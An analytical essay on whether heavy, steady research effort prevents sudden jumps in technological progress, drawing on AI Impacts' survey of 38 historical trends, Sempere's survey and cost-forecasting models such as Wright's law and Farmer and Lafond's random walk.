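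If batteries suddenly became much lighter, a critic could say that the largest field had jumped, and a defender could reply that the field had become large only recently. If turbines did, they could disagree about whether 1,000 researchers count when only 50 of them care about weight. A tester therefore has to choose a measure that fits the claim. The steady-effort claim needs a measure of whether effort has stayed high for many years, preferably effort aimed at the metric. The neglect claim needs a measure of how directly the research targets the metric. The new-use claim needs two figures, one for past research on the technology and another for effort on the task it is about to enter.

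### How effort data can mislead

Success often attracts funding and researchers, so counting effort from after a jump can make a field look busier than it was when the jump happened. Suppose 50 people work on a material for five years, one of them makes a major discovery, and 1,000 people work on it for the next five. The average over the decade is 525, more than ten times the number working on the material when the discovery was made. Something like this happened after the superconductor discoveries of the 1980s. This error biases the test against Christiano's view, and using only effort from before the jump avoids it.

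Reverse causation could also favor his view. A field with many small, profitable improvements available can employ a lot of people, because most of them will find something useful, while a field with only a few large discoveries to make may not attract or support many researchers. Smooth progress would then cause high effort. Measuring effort at an earlier date would not solve this problem, since funders may have known for years which kind of field it was. Better evidence would come from funding that changed for unrelated reasons, such as a general cut in a government's budget.

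Secret work is harder to correct for. Governments restrict some publications for national security, and firms hide research from their competitors. A historian who relied on papers from the early 1940s would miss most of the Manhattan Project. Secrecy can also make gradual progress look sudden, so low measured effort and apparent jumps could occur together even if effort had no influence on jumps.

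Fields also benefit from research done for other purposes. A discovery in materials science may improve computer chips without appearing in any chipmaker's budget. This did not worry Bloom and colleagues, because outside help would make chip researchers look more productive, and they had found that productivity was falling. It is a bigger problem for a study of jumps. A small field may suddenly advance because a large related field has spent decades on a component it needs. Recording the small field as neglected would be correct in one sense, but its jump still depended on a lot of research.

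Well-funded fields usually leave more records, and this alone can make their progress look smoother. For example, a metric might grow by 1 percent a year for a long time and then speed up to 10 percent. If it is measured every year, the first measurement after the change is less than nine years ahead of the old trend, which is too small a lead to count even as a moderate jump. If the technology improves in exactly the same way but nobody measures it until twenty years after the change, the metric has increased 6.7-fold, which is a jump of about 172 years.

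A heavily researched field may look smoother because its progress is measured more often. More attempts may also make the actual steps smaller, as Christiano expects when several firms compete to sell a slightly better product. To correct for the difference in measurement, a tester can delete points from the denser record until both records have similar gaps. If the heavily researched field still looks smoother, the number of measurements can't fully explain the difference.

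### The boundaries of a field

All these measures assume that the tester knows where a field begins and ends, and the choice of boundary can change the result. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, so their success fits the view that surprises come from uncrowded fields. But people had been flying in balloons and airships for years, so the Wrights' field was busier if it includes all flight.

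A commenter on the 2021 debates between Christiano and Yudkowsky thought this flexibility could make Christiano's claim impossible to refute. Almost any invention is the only one of its kind if it is described narrowly enough. When a small startup beats a large company, a defender can say that nobody else was working on the startup's particular problem, though one could equally well say that the field was software, which was crowded. Similarly, if a small group suddenly built a transformative AI with a new technique, a defender could point out that hardly anyone had been working on that technique, even though AI as a whole was crowded.

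Another commenter replied that the choice of boundary need not make the claim empty, because averaging should make broad fields less jumpy than narrow ones. But one must still choose how to average. Depending on the weights, the Manhattan Project might be a small step in military technology as a whole, even though it had an enormous effect.

Christiano's own reply was more useful because it defined the field by the task, not the method. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at a task that people care about a lot, even a task as broad as making money. He accepted that this happens sometimes, but thought it accounted for a minority of progress. Under this definition, a defender of the hypothesis can't excuse a sudden jump by saying that few people had worked on the winning method.

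Breeders had spent centuries trying to produce faster horses when the car, which came from outside horse breeding, replaced them. The car is irrelevant if research effort is measured for the field of horse breeding, but it competes directly with the horse if effort is measured for the task of carrying people quickly over land. In the second case, Christiano's view predicts that the car should not have been far better than the horse when it arrived. He thought it wasn't, because there were many bad cars before there were usable ones, though he said he did not know the history well. His critics answered that those bad cars attracted little attention for a long time, so they would not have helped someone who had invested in horses.

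The safest rule is to define the field by a task. The tester first writes down what users at the time wanted done and which metric reflects it. The tester then counts everyone who was trying to improve performance at that task, by any method, up to a date before the suspected jump, and only then checks whether a jump occurred. The same boundary has to apply to effort and progress, so a tester who counts every aeronautical engineer should not measure only the progress of gliders.

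One reasonable way to define the Wrights' task is carrying a person through the air to a chosen destination, which puts balloonists and airship builders in the same field. By that definition the Flyer of 1903 was not a jump, because it flew only a few hundred feet at best and airships could already carry people for miles. If the task is powered flight in a machine heavier than air, the Wrights did something new in a small field, but there was no earlier trend of successful flights from which to calculate a jump in years. Neither definition gives a clear case of a sudden advance in a crowded field. Later aircraft records are easier to judge because we can compare them with earlier ones.

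The rule still leaves some freedom, because people can describe a task broadly or narrowly. A bomb's task could be to release energy, to destroy a city or to win a war. Records and prices from the time can help show which task people cared about. A tester can also repeat the analysis with a broader and a narrower task. If a field looks smooth under one description and jumpy under another, both results belong in the comparison.

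## What a survey of 38 historical trends shows

The largest survey of jumps so far, by AI Impacts, contains no figures for research spending or staff. So it can be used to test the effect of research effort only indirectly, by comparing metrics that people were probably trying hard to improve with metrics that probably mattered less to them.

### How AI Impacts found its cases

AI Impacts asked for examples of possible jumps on Facebook and Quora, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden changes. It also offered bounties of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples, according to Discover Magazine's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. By the end of 2019, the researchers had still not fully examined about fifty suggestions. They favored cases with easy-to-find data, and they often measured several metrics for the same technology.

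The survey covered 38 trends in about 21 areas. AI Impacts found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the trends, and at least one large jump in 15. There were 88 jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. One event can cause jumps in several trends, so AI Impacts also counted events. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, and the 14 large, robust ones came from ten.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a large, robust jump. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because people had suggested many of these cases for their apparent suddenness. AI Impacts treats its rates as rough upper bounds, partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps at other times. Grace also noted that her team found many jumps where it had not been looking for them, so the search may have favored trends with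 jumps less than the team intended.

The survey leaves out metrics that start from zero. When a company makes its first scooter of a new model, the number of those scooters in the world goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such cases separately because every new product produces such a jump. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it also excludes inventions that do something nobody had measured before, and some of those probably come from small, neglected fields.

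### Features and main purposes

AI Impacts separated technical metrics, such as the energy of a particle, from metrics of usable products, whole industries and society at large. It also sorted metrics by how closely they matched the purpose of the work. Features, such as ship size, are desirable but not the main purpose, while performance metrics, such as the cotton one worker can clean in a day, roughly capture it. A few metrics were meant to capture overall value, including cost.

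| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps per trend | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

The survey comes closest to testing whether neglected technologies jump more often when it compares product features with product performance. If people put most of their effort into a product's main purpose, its other features should jump more often. The survey found large jumps in 11 of the 16 product-feature trends and in none of the six product-performance trends.

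Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a lopsided result if the kind of metric made no difference. There are 22 trends in the two groups, and 11 of them had a large jump. If those 11 fell at random, the first performance trend would have an 11 in 22 chance of avoiding one. The second would then have a 10 in 21 chance, and so on for all six:

(11/22) × (10/21) × (9/20) × (8/19) × (7/18) × (6/17) ≈ 0.006

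That is about one chance in 160, counting only differences in the direction the neglect claim predicts (a one-sided test). Counting equally extreme differences in either direction doubles the probability to about 0.012.

This makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The test assumes that the 22 trends are independent, but many of them overlap. Judging from the individual case studies, the 11 product-feature trends with large jumps seem to be four records of structure height, three of speed across the Atlantic, two of ship size, and one each for bridges and altitude. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* tracks four records separately, for the tallest structure ever, the tallest freestanding structure ever, the tallest freestanding structure at the time, and the tallest building. The first two are identical until 1954, when cable-supported radio masts became the tallest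 structures. One pyramid produces a jump in three of the four records.

The categories are also a matter of judgment, and the researchers who assigned them had also measured the jumps, so they could have known which answer would fit. For example, speed across the Atlantic is only one feature of a passenger ship, but delivering a message quickly is most of the point of a telegraph. Separately, AI Impacts did not count the two obscure early cotton gins as large jumps, despite their scores, probably because it suspected that earlier records were missing. If it had counted them, one of the six performance trends would have had a large jump.

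The probabilities below come from repeating the same test with other reasonable choices.

| Treatment of the data | Product features with a large jump | Product performance with a large jump | One-sided probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As published | 11 of 16 | 0 of 6 | 0.006 |
| Four height records merged into one | 8 of 13 | 0 of 6 | 0.017 |
| Height, Atlantic speed and ship size merged into one trend each | 5 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 0.058 |
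| Early cotton gins counted | 11 of 16 | 1 of 6 | 0.043 |
| Atlantic speeds treated as performance | 8 of 13 | 3 of 9 | 0.19 |

The difference is always in the same direction, but it can easily become weak enough to be a coincidence. Some of it could also come from how AI Impacts chose its cases. Grace pointed out that features and performance metrics might jump equally often, but that outsiders are better at spotting jumps in features. For example, anyone can see that an enormous ship is unusual, but only people who keep accounts can see a sudden fall in the cost of cleaning cotton.

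A bigger problem is that none of this measures effort. A metric that isn't closely tied to a product's main purpose can still attract a lot of work, as speed did among the shipping lines that competed for the Atlantic record. And a performance metric can be neglected if few people work on the product, which may well have been true of cotton gins in the early 1700s.

Even on the published figures, neglect cannot explain the whole pattern, because technical features averaged only 1.0 jumps per trend, against 4.6 for product features. One difference is that a designer can often choose a product's features. A rich enough client can order a ship five times larger than any other, but not a superconductor that works at a much higher temperature. Trends in the size of objects averaged more than five jumps, compared with about two for all trends. This suggests many of the jumps in product features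 reflect one client's unusual wishes.

### The ten clearest jumps

Another approach is to ask how much work came before each of the ten events behind the large, robust jumps. The last column below is a cautious judgment based on their histories rather than on budgets or staff records. It may understate the earlier work, because knowing that a jump occurred can make it too easy to see neglect beforehand.

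| Event | Date | Metric | Jump in years | Effort beforehand |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Structure height | About 9,000 | Unknown; a single royal project |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Busy industry, but one designer's idea of a useful size |
| First Atlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A private venture with several attempts in two years |
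| Second Atlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Little support for years, then new money |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Heavy wartime work on artillery, but not on altitude |
| First nonstop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | A growing field, with several teams competing for a prize |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | 132 | Established profession and a public agency's bridge division |
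| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 6,800 | A sudden and very large wartime program |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | State rocket programs, probably large |
| High-temperature superconductor | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | Decades of research, then a rush after a discovery in 1986 |

Few of these jumps followed a long period of high, steady effort aimed directly at the metric. The George Washington Bridge is the closest example. But effort was not uniformly low in most of the other cases. Some jumps followed a surge in effort, and others happened when a technology from one busy field entered another.

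The Pyramid of Djoser is the oldest case and the hardest to interpret. It was nearly five times as tall as the previous record holder, a 13-meter Mesopotamian temple platform. Builders had taken about seven thousand years to raise the record from 5 meters to 13. Grace doubted the 13-meter figure because the temple on top of the platform looked about as tall as the platform itself. But even if the earlier record was 26 meters, the jump would probably still equal more than a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

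Nobody knows how many builders had tried to go higher, but the pyramid's design developed in stages. Earlier Egyptian tombs were mastabas, low rectangular buildings with flat roofs. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Step Pyramid of Djoser at Saqqara*, the architect Imhotep copied in stone what Egyptians had built from mud brick and reeds. The central tomb went through several plans as a mastaba before it became a stack of six mastaba-like levels. The builders laid the stones at an inward slant to keep the mass from breaking apart. The height record contains only the finished pyramid, so this experimentation appears as one jump, which resembles Christiano's point about secret projects.

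Egyptian pyramids reached 146.5 meters within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The pyramids had shown that such heights were possible, so the long gap suggests that the record depended as much on what rulers would pay for as on what builders knew, and that the jump came from a surge of spending on a few tombs.

The George Washington Bridge is harder to reconcile with the steady-effort claim. Bridge building was an old profession, and new bridges had repeatedly broken the record for the longest span since the 1820s. STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes how the growth of suburbs and car ownership created public demand for new crossings. The Port of New York Authority, founded in 1921, set up a bridge division to design them. In 1924 the engineer Othmar Ammann proposed a main span of about 3,500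 feet across the Hudson River, more than twice the length of any earlier suspension bridge's main span.

A new theory helped make this practical. Engineers usually stiffened the deck of a long suspension bridge with trusses, but Ammann relied on the then unconfirmed idea that a very long deck needs less stiffening because its own weight resists movement. Grace reports that long spans were typically about 60 times as long as their decks were thick, while the span of Ammann's bridge was about 350 times as long. The site probably mattered too. One tower was to stand near each shore, and a bridge that reached only two-thirds of the way between them would have been useless. Engineers had less reason to attempt such a length across other rivers.

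AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* puts the jump at 132 years, but the record follows neither a straight line nor a steady percentage gain. The researchers divided it into five periods, and the size of most jumps depends on where the boundaries are drawn. The George Washington Bridge was one of five bridges that still counted as jumps in every version they tried. Measured as a multiple of the previous record, though, it was a modest advance compared with the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Several similar cases with good records of effort would refute the steady-effort claim, but one bridge does not, especially as nobody has measured how much work went into longer spans before 1924.

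The Paris Gun fits the neglect claim better. Germany used it in 1918 to shell Paris from about 120 kilometers away, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) gives the shells' greatest height as 42.3 kilometers, a 227-year jump. Artillery was receiving enormous effort at the time, but the gunners wanted range, and the height was a side effect. Ignoring air resistance, a shell's peak height is its range multiplied by the tangent of the firing angle and divided by four, so a shot of 130 kilometers at 50 degrees rises about 39 kilometers.

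The gun was also a poor weapon. *Paris Gun begins bombardment of Paris* says each 120-kilogram shell carried 7 kilograms of explosive. The gun was only accurate enough to hit a city, and its barrel needed replacing after 65 shots. The Germans fired 351 shells and killed 256 people, but their main aim was to frighten the population. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building. If that is right, the altitude record jumped because someone finally wanted an unusual combination of long range and little destructive power. Testing for a jump in long-range bombardment would require a record of artillery ranges, which the survey does not include.

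A small change to the metric can also remove most of the jumps in altitude. The altitude record for human-made objects has jumped at least ten years ahead of its trend six times since 1783. When AI Impacts (2022) counted only heights that a person had reached, and included mountain climbing, it found one such jump since 1800. That was Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight in 1961, which was 23 years ahead of the trend.

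### Smooth progress in accelerators and telecommunications

Particle accelerators seem to support the steady-effort claim. These machines drive particles to very high speeds for experiments. Governments have spent heavily on them since the Second World War, and reaching higher energies is one of the main reasons to build a new one. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) tracks the energy of the particles, the energy available in a collision, and the Lorentz factor, a measure of how strongly relativity affects a moving particle. None of the three jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress.

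However, the three metrics all come from the same chart in a university physics course, and for a given kind of particle the Lorentz factor is just its total energy divided by a constant, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. The metrics also grew exponentially, so the bias toward finding jumps in slow fields applies here. If energy had grown tenfold every decade, a new machine would have needed to beat the forecast by a factor of ten to count even as a moderate jump. AI Impacts gives no funding history, so we can't tell from this case whether progress became smoother as budgets grew.

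Engineers often rate a communication system by multiplying the data it carries per second by the distance it can carry that data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in this metric between 1840 and 2015, in the same metric for optical fibers alone between 1975 and 2000, or in the capacity of Atlantic cables between 1956 and 2018. According to a 2023 note, the work contains uncorrected errors, but AI Impacts thinks they probably do not affect this conclusion.

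Whether optical fiber counts as a jump also depends on the choice of curve. Assuming that earlier progress was exponential, the arrival of fiber was a 27-year jump. AI Impacts preferred a double exponential, on which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, because it fit the data better. On that curve there is no jump. The chart also leaves out many minor improvements. AI Impacts estimated that the first commercial fibers were probably no more than twice as good as the best copper cables then in use, which is about six years of progress at the rate of the time.

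This counts against the new-use claim, because a new technology replaced a dominant one with only a narrow advantage over it. It is weaker evidence about steady effort, since investment in telecommunications was not always steady. The capacity of Atlantic cables grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001, then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suspects that heavy investment during the internet boom caused both. If so, a surge in spending temporarily changed the pace of growth without causing a jump.

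### A sample that was not looking for jumps

Sempere's survey of 50 technologies avoids some of AI Impacts' selection bias. He took the technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had no particular interest in sudden progress. He then read about each one, usually on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50, or 24 percent, had big jumps.

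These judgments are rough. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies and found jumps in only three, all large and robust, whereas Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausible big jumps. If AI Impacts' methods would confirm about three in seven of his 12 big jumps, the share of technologies with a large, robust jump falls to about 10 percent. Sempere's own guess was 8 percent. Both figures are well below the 32 percent in AI Impacts' survey, as one would expect if AI Impacts had mostly examined likely candidates. But the comparison is inexact, because Sempere counted technologies and AI Impacts counted trends.

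Sempere also compared broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow ones, such as condoms. He thought broad fields might attract more talent and money, and that a breakthrough in one part of a broad field would have less effect on the whole. Both would make broad fields smoother. Yet big jumps were equally common in the two groups, at 24 percent:

| Size of jump | Broad fields (21) | Narrow fields (29) |
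|---|---:|---:|
| Big | 24% | 24% |
| Medium | 29% | 10% |
| Small | 14% | 28% |
| None | 33% | 38% |

The 24 percent figures represent five broad fields and seven narrow ones. With so few fields, the true rates could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. A broad field also has more places where a jump can happen, which could offset any smoothing. Breadth is a poor measure of research effort too, since a narrow field can have many researchers and a broad one few.

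The list of big jumps is more informative about effort than this comparison. At least four of the 12 jumps, in nuclear technology, radar, rockets and spaceflight, came during wartime or Cold War programs with heavy state funding. Spending on these programs had risen quickly, so the jumps are evidence against the claim that money always makes progress smoother, but not against the narrower claim that steady effort does.

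### Other possible explanations

Even if heavily researched technologies jump less often, research effort may not be the reason. Another possible reason is age, since older fields have had more time both to attract researchers and to use up their easy breakthroughs. If age were the main explanation, jumps should happen soon after a technology appears. Sempere's data do not fit this very well. For 11 of his big jumps, he counted the years since the technology began, or since 1750 if it was older. The average was 88 years, and six of the jumps came after more than 90. This is a crude test, since he did not check how often technologies of each age went without a jump.

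The number of parts in a technology could also affect how prone it is to sudden jumps, but complexity does not seem to explain the survey's main pattern. A car's top speed depends on its engine, fuel, tires and body, so a breakthrough in one of them may have little effect on the car's speed. A fuel's energy content depends on much less. Complicated products also tend to need more researchers, so someone comparing well-funded and poorly funded fields could easily mistake an effect of complexity for an effect of effort. But Grace found that the eight trends closest to basic physics, which one would expect to depend on fewer parts, were not especially prone to sudden jumps.

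Economic importance is harder to separate from effort, because it is one of the main reasons people invest. AI Impacts argues that when a goal is important, people have usually made some progress toward it by other means, so a new technology replaces something only slightly worse. Penicillin was a famous breakthrough, for example, but doctors already had an effective, though unpleasant, drug for syphilis. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used, and Grace's team found no jump in deaths or cases. On this argument, importance makes progress smoother by producing earlier alternatives as well as by attracting current research. A fair test of effort's effect would compare metrics of similar importance that received different amounts of effort.

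The length and quality of the records may also affect how many jumps appear. Most of the jumps that AI Impacts found happened after 1800, which may reflect faster progress or simply better data. Early records are often very poor. For example, the highest object before the balloon flights of the 1780s may have been debris from a gunpowder store that exploded in 1280. AI Impacts estimates that the debris rose about 2.5 kilometers, but early kites might have gone as high. Some product-feature trends, such as altitude and structure height, go back thousands of years, while the record for cotton gins starts in about 1720. A longer record gives more opportunities for jumps, and long gaps can make gradual progress look sudden.

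The shape of a trend also seems related to whether it has jumps. Ten of the 38 trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had a jump. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. Some of those ten may really have been less regular, but others may just have been hard to extrapolate. Any test of whether research effort reduces jumps would have to separate these two explanations.

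### How much data a real test would need

The survey is also much too small to settle the question. AI Impacts found an average of one large, robust jump per thousand years of a typical trend. At that rate, ten trends with 200-year records, or 2,000 trend-years in total, would be expected to contain about two such jumps.

The statistical notes *Sample Size Rates* reproduce a standard formula from a 1991 handbook on medical trials, edited by P.G. Smith and Richard Morrow. Its original purpose was to compare how often people in two groups fall ill, but it works equally well for jumps:

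trend-years in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates of jumps in poorly and heavily researched technologies, respectively. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

Suppose lightly researched technologies jump at a rate of 0.001 per year and heavy research halves that rate. Detecting the difference would take about 47,000 trend-years of data in each group, or 235 trends with 200 years of records each. If heavy research cut the rate to a quarter, it would take about 17,400 trend-years in each group, or 87 such trends.

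If trend-years are divided evenly between the two groups, the total number of jumps needed to detect a difference depends only on its size. Detecting a halving takes about 71 large, robust jumps, and detecting a fourfold difference takes about 22. AI Impacts found 14, from ten events. Even if all 14 were independent and the trend-years were evenly divided, they would be enough to detect only a difference of about sevenfold or more. The formula is also unreliable for such small numbers.

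Poor measures of research effort make a difference even harder to detect. If heavy research cuts the rate of sudden jumps to a quarter, but the tester puts one trend in five into the wrong group, the apparent rates become 0.00085 and 0.0004. The fourfold difference then looks about twofold, and each group needs about 48,000 trend-years of data instead of 17,400.

The average rate of 0.001 may also be too high. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, so a short trend with one jump has a large influence. For example, if one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has none in 4,900, their average rate is 0.005, but their pooled rate is one jump in 5,000 years, or 0.0002. When AI Impacts pooled the years from all its trends, it also got about 0.0002, though thousands of years of sparse early records lower that figure. At that rate, every requirement in trend-years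 would be five times as large.

Counting smaller jumps could reduce these numbers. Jumps of ten years or more are about six times as common in the survey as large, robust ones, so a test that used them all would need about a sixth as many trend-years. But more than three-quarters of those jumps were not robust, and many may come from gaps in the records. Measuring the size of every step would use much more of the data than counting only the rare big ones, but it requires records frequent enough to separate one step from the next.

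## What cost, performance and citation databases show

The survey of 38 trends found too few large jumps to show whether research effort prevents them. Databases that record a technology's cost or performance every year offer more observations, because each year's change counts, however small. Researchers have compiled several of these databases, mostly to forecast prices. Others have used patents and citations to ask whether bigger fields advance differently from smaller ones.

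### Moore's law and Wright's law

Most of the work on costs starts from one of two simple rules. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but researchers now use the name for any steady percentage improvement over time. For costs, the formula is:

cost = starting cost × e^(−rate × years)

Wright's law, or the experience curve, relates cost to the total number of units made so far:

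cost = cost of the first unit × (total units made)^(−b)

Each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The engineer Theodore Wright proposed this rule for airplanes in 1936. He considered only cheaper manufacturing of a fixed design (*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, 2016), but later researchers extended the rule to whole industries whose designs were changing.

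Suppose a product costs $100, and each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent (b is then 0.32). The cost is $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51.20 after three. If total production doubles every three years, the cost falls by 7.2 percent a year, and Moore's law fits just as well as Wright's law. The two laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of total production changes. If orders surge and the fourth doubling takes one year, Wright's law predicts a cost of $40.96 after that year, while Moore's law predicts $47.53.

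Even after this surge, the product is only two years ahead of the old trend. To get ten years ahead within one year, its makers would have to multiply total production almost 13-fold. If Wright's law holds, a surge in production will therefore usually speed up improvement rather than cause a jump. Wartime factories offer a natural experiment on whether production causes the fall in cost.

The rules are hard to tell apart in ordinary times. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from the data up to a past date and checking them against what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was "not far behind," according to their summary, which *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes. The square root of the error in the logarithm of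 cost grew by about 0.025 for each extra year of forecasting, so doubling the forecast horizon roughly quadrupled the error.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond and colleagues compared the two rules again on 51 products and technologies and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. In the vast majority of cases, both rules erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is not much evidence against a role for effort, because when production grows at a constant rate, it adds no information to a forecast based on time.

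Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied performance rather than cost, and compared time with measures of effort such as cumulative production. For each of 28 areas of technology, they chose a metric close to what buyers want, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and fitted an exponential curve. The growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, ranged from 3 to 65 percent a year and averaged 23 percent. At the slowest rate performance doubles every 23 years, and at the fastest about every 13 months. But the fitted curves smooth out any jumps in the data, so these rates cannot show how steady the progress was.

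### Progress as a random walk

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) kept the irregularities in their cost data and measured them. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling. Chemicals and metals made up 39 of the remaining 53, and the rest included solar panels, computer hardware, beer and milk.

Their model is a random walk with drift:

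this year's log cost = last year's log cost + average change + noise

The average change, or drift, is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The noise is a random number that varies from year to year and averages zero. Its standard deviation, K, measures how far a typical year strays from the average. For solar modules the drift is −0.10 and K is 0.15, so the price falls by about 10 percent a year on average, but a rise of 5 percent or a fall of 22 percent in a single year is ordinary.

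In this random walk model, the noise accumulates. If solar modules suddenly become 30 percent cheaper, the next forecast starts from the new price, while a forecast from a conventional trend line would have the price drift back toward the line. A lucky year is then much like a jump that permanently lowers the price but doesn't change the future pace of improvement. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better than a trend line, especially over short periods.

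They tested the model by hindcasting, using only the five most recent yearly changes to estimate the drift and the noise. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. If each year's noise is independent, the typical error should follow this formula:

(typical error in log cost)² = K² × (years ahead + (years ahead)² / years of past data)

The first term in the brackets comes from future noise and the second from not knowing the true drift. For solar modules, with 33 years of past data, the typical error ten years ahead is 0.54, or a factor of 1.7 in price.

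This formula had the right shape, but the actual squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. Farmer and Lafond could explain the difference by assuming that about 63 percent of each year's surprise repeats in the following year. With that change, the typical ten-year error for solar modules rises to a factor of about two. Some of the repetition may come from averaging prices over each year, which spreads a sudden change across two entries. Estimates for individual technologies suggested that only about 25 percent repeats, so the model does not fit perfectly.

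If sudden jumps were common, the noise would have heavy tails, with more extreme years than a normal distribution predicts. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of this. In simulations, heavy tails mostly increased the errors of short-range forecasts, but the real errors were also too large at long range. Trends did sometimes break, with several clear examples in their data, but they found that these breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

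This counts against frequent jumps in cost, but it could easily miss rare ones. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 points. Estimating the noise from five changes also produces occasional huge misses, because five calm years can make a technology look steadier than it is. Even if the noise were normally distributed, about one forecast in 130 would miss by more than five times its expected error, compared with about one in 1.7 million if the noise were known exactly. A few real jumps could go unnoticed among these misses.

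### Noise measured in years

Faster technologies were noisier. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the 53 technologies:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement

The line accounts for 87 percent of the variation in K. The researchers knew of no reason to expect this relationship, but suggested that investors might accept more risk for faster progress, or that fast improvement might make fluctuations larger.

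Dividing K by the yearly improvement expresses the noise in years of progress, the unit AI Impacts uses for jumps. The last two columns below, calculated from Farmer and Lafond's estimates, are approximate, especially for milk and aluminum, whose rates are rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Technology | Yearly improvement | Noise (K) | Typical surprise in years | Ten-year jump, in multiples of K |
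|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Milk, US | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Primary aluminum | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 18 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 10 |

Aluminum makes a ten-year jump if its price falls 18 percent below the forecast, which should happen about once in 160 years with normal noise. For hard drives to make a ten-year jump, they would have to be 330 times cheaper than forecast, which would effectively never happen, even though their yearly percentage forecast errors are four times as large as aluminum's.

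Milk improves as slowly as aluminum but is much steadier, so a slow trend does not always produce long surprises. On average, though, the fitted line implies:

typical surprise in years = 0.76 + 0.02 / yearly improvement

This gives 0.8 years for a technology improving by 50 percent a year, 2.8 years for one improving by 1 percent, and about 21 years for one improving by 0.1 percent, roughly the speed of explosives before 1945. The last figure extrapolates far beyond the data, but if the line roughly holds, ten-year jumps in very slow trends are mostly ordinary noise. This is another reason to give little weight to the many moderate jumps in AI Impacts' survey.

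Ordinary noise cannot explain the large jumps. A 100-year jump in the price of aluminum would be 25 times its usual noise. If costs follow Farmer and Lafond's model, they should never show a jump like the *Great Eastern*. A likely reason for the difference is that a price series averages over many sellers, so one client's unusual order barely changes it.

### Long waits and sudden steps

Other researchers have found that performance often stays flat for years and then jumps. The marketing scholars Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years. Arc-discharge lamps, a competing technology, improved every few years and overtook them, but a substantial improvement later put gas-discharge lamps ahead again.

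Sood and colleagues built this pattern into their model of steps and waits. For each of their 25 technologies, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured in units such as light per watt or pixels per square inch. In their model, performance doesn't change between steps. Incandescent lamps improved by about 12 percent at a time, after waits that averaged almost 20 years. Optical fiber improved about ninefold at a time, with waits of less than two years.

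They then used each model to predict the last five years of data. Their own step model had a median error of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for assuming no change and 0.45 for a steady exponential. The step model's error fell to 0.13 when it included information such as the number of competing technologies, but on a percentage measure of error it only tied with several smooth curves. The results are good evidence that the best product on sale often goes years without improving, but weaker evidence for this particular model.

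AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) also shows long pauses. Its 11 records contain 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus. The researchers identified the periods and plateaus by eye and were looking for examples of stagnation, so the counts are weak evidence of how common plateaus are.

Much of the apparent disagreement between these findings and Farmer and Lafond's comes from the different questions they asked. When Sood and colleagues concluded that Moore's law does not apply across markets, they meant that few technologies improve as fast as the doubling every 18 months that Moore's law describes for computer chips. Farmer and Lafond let each technology have its own rate of improvement, so they would not have expected a common rate either.

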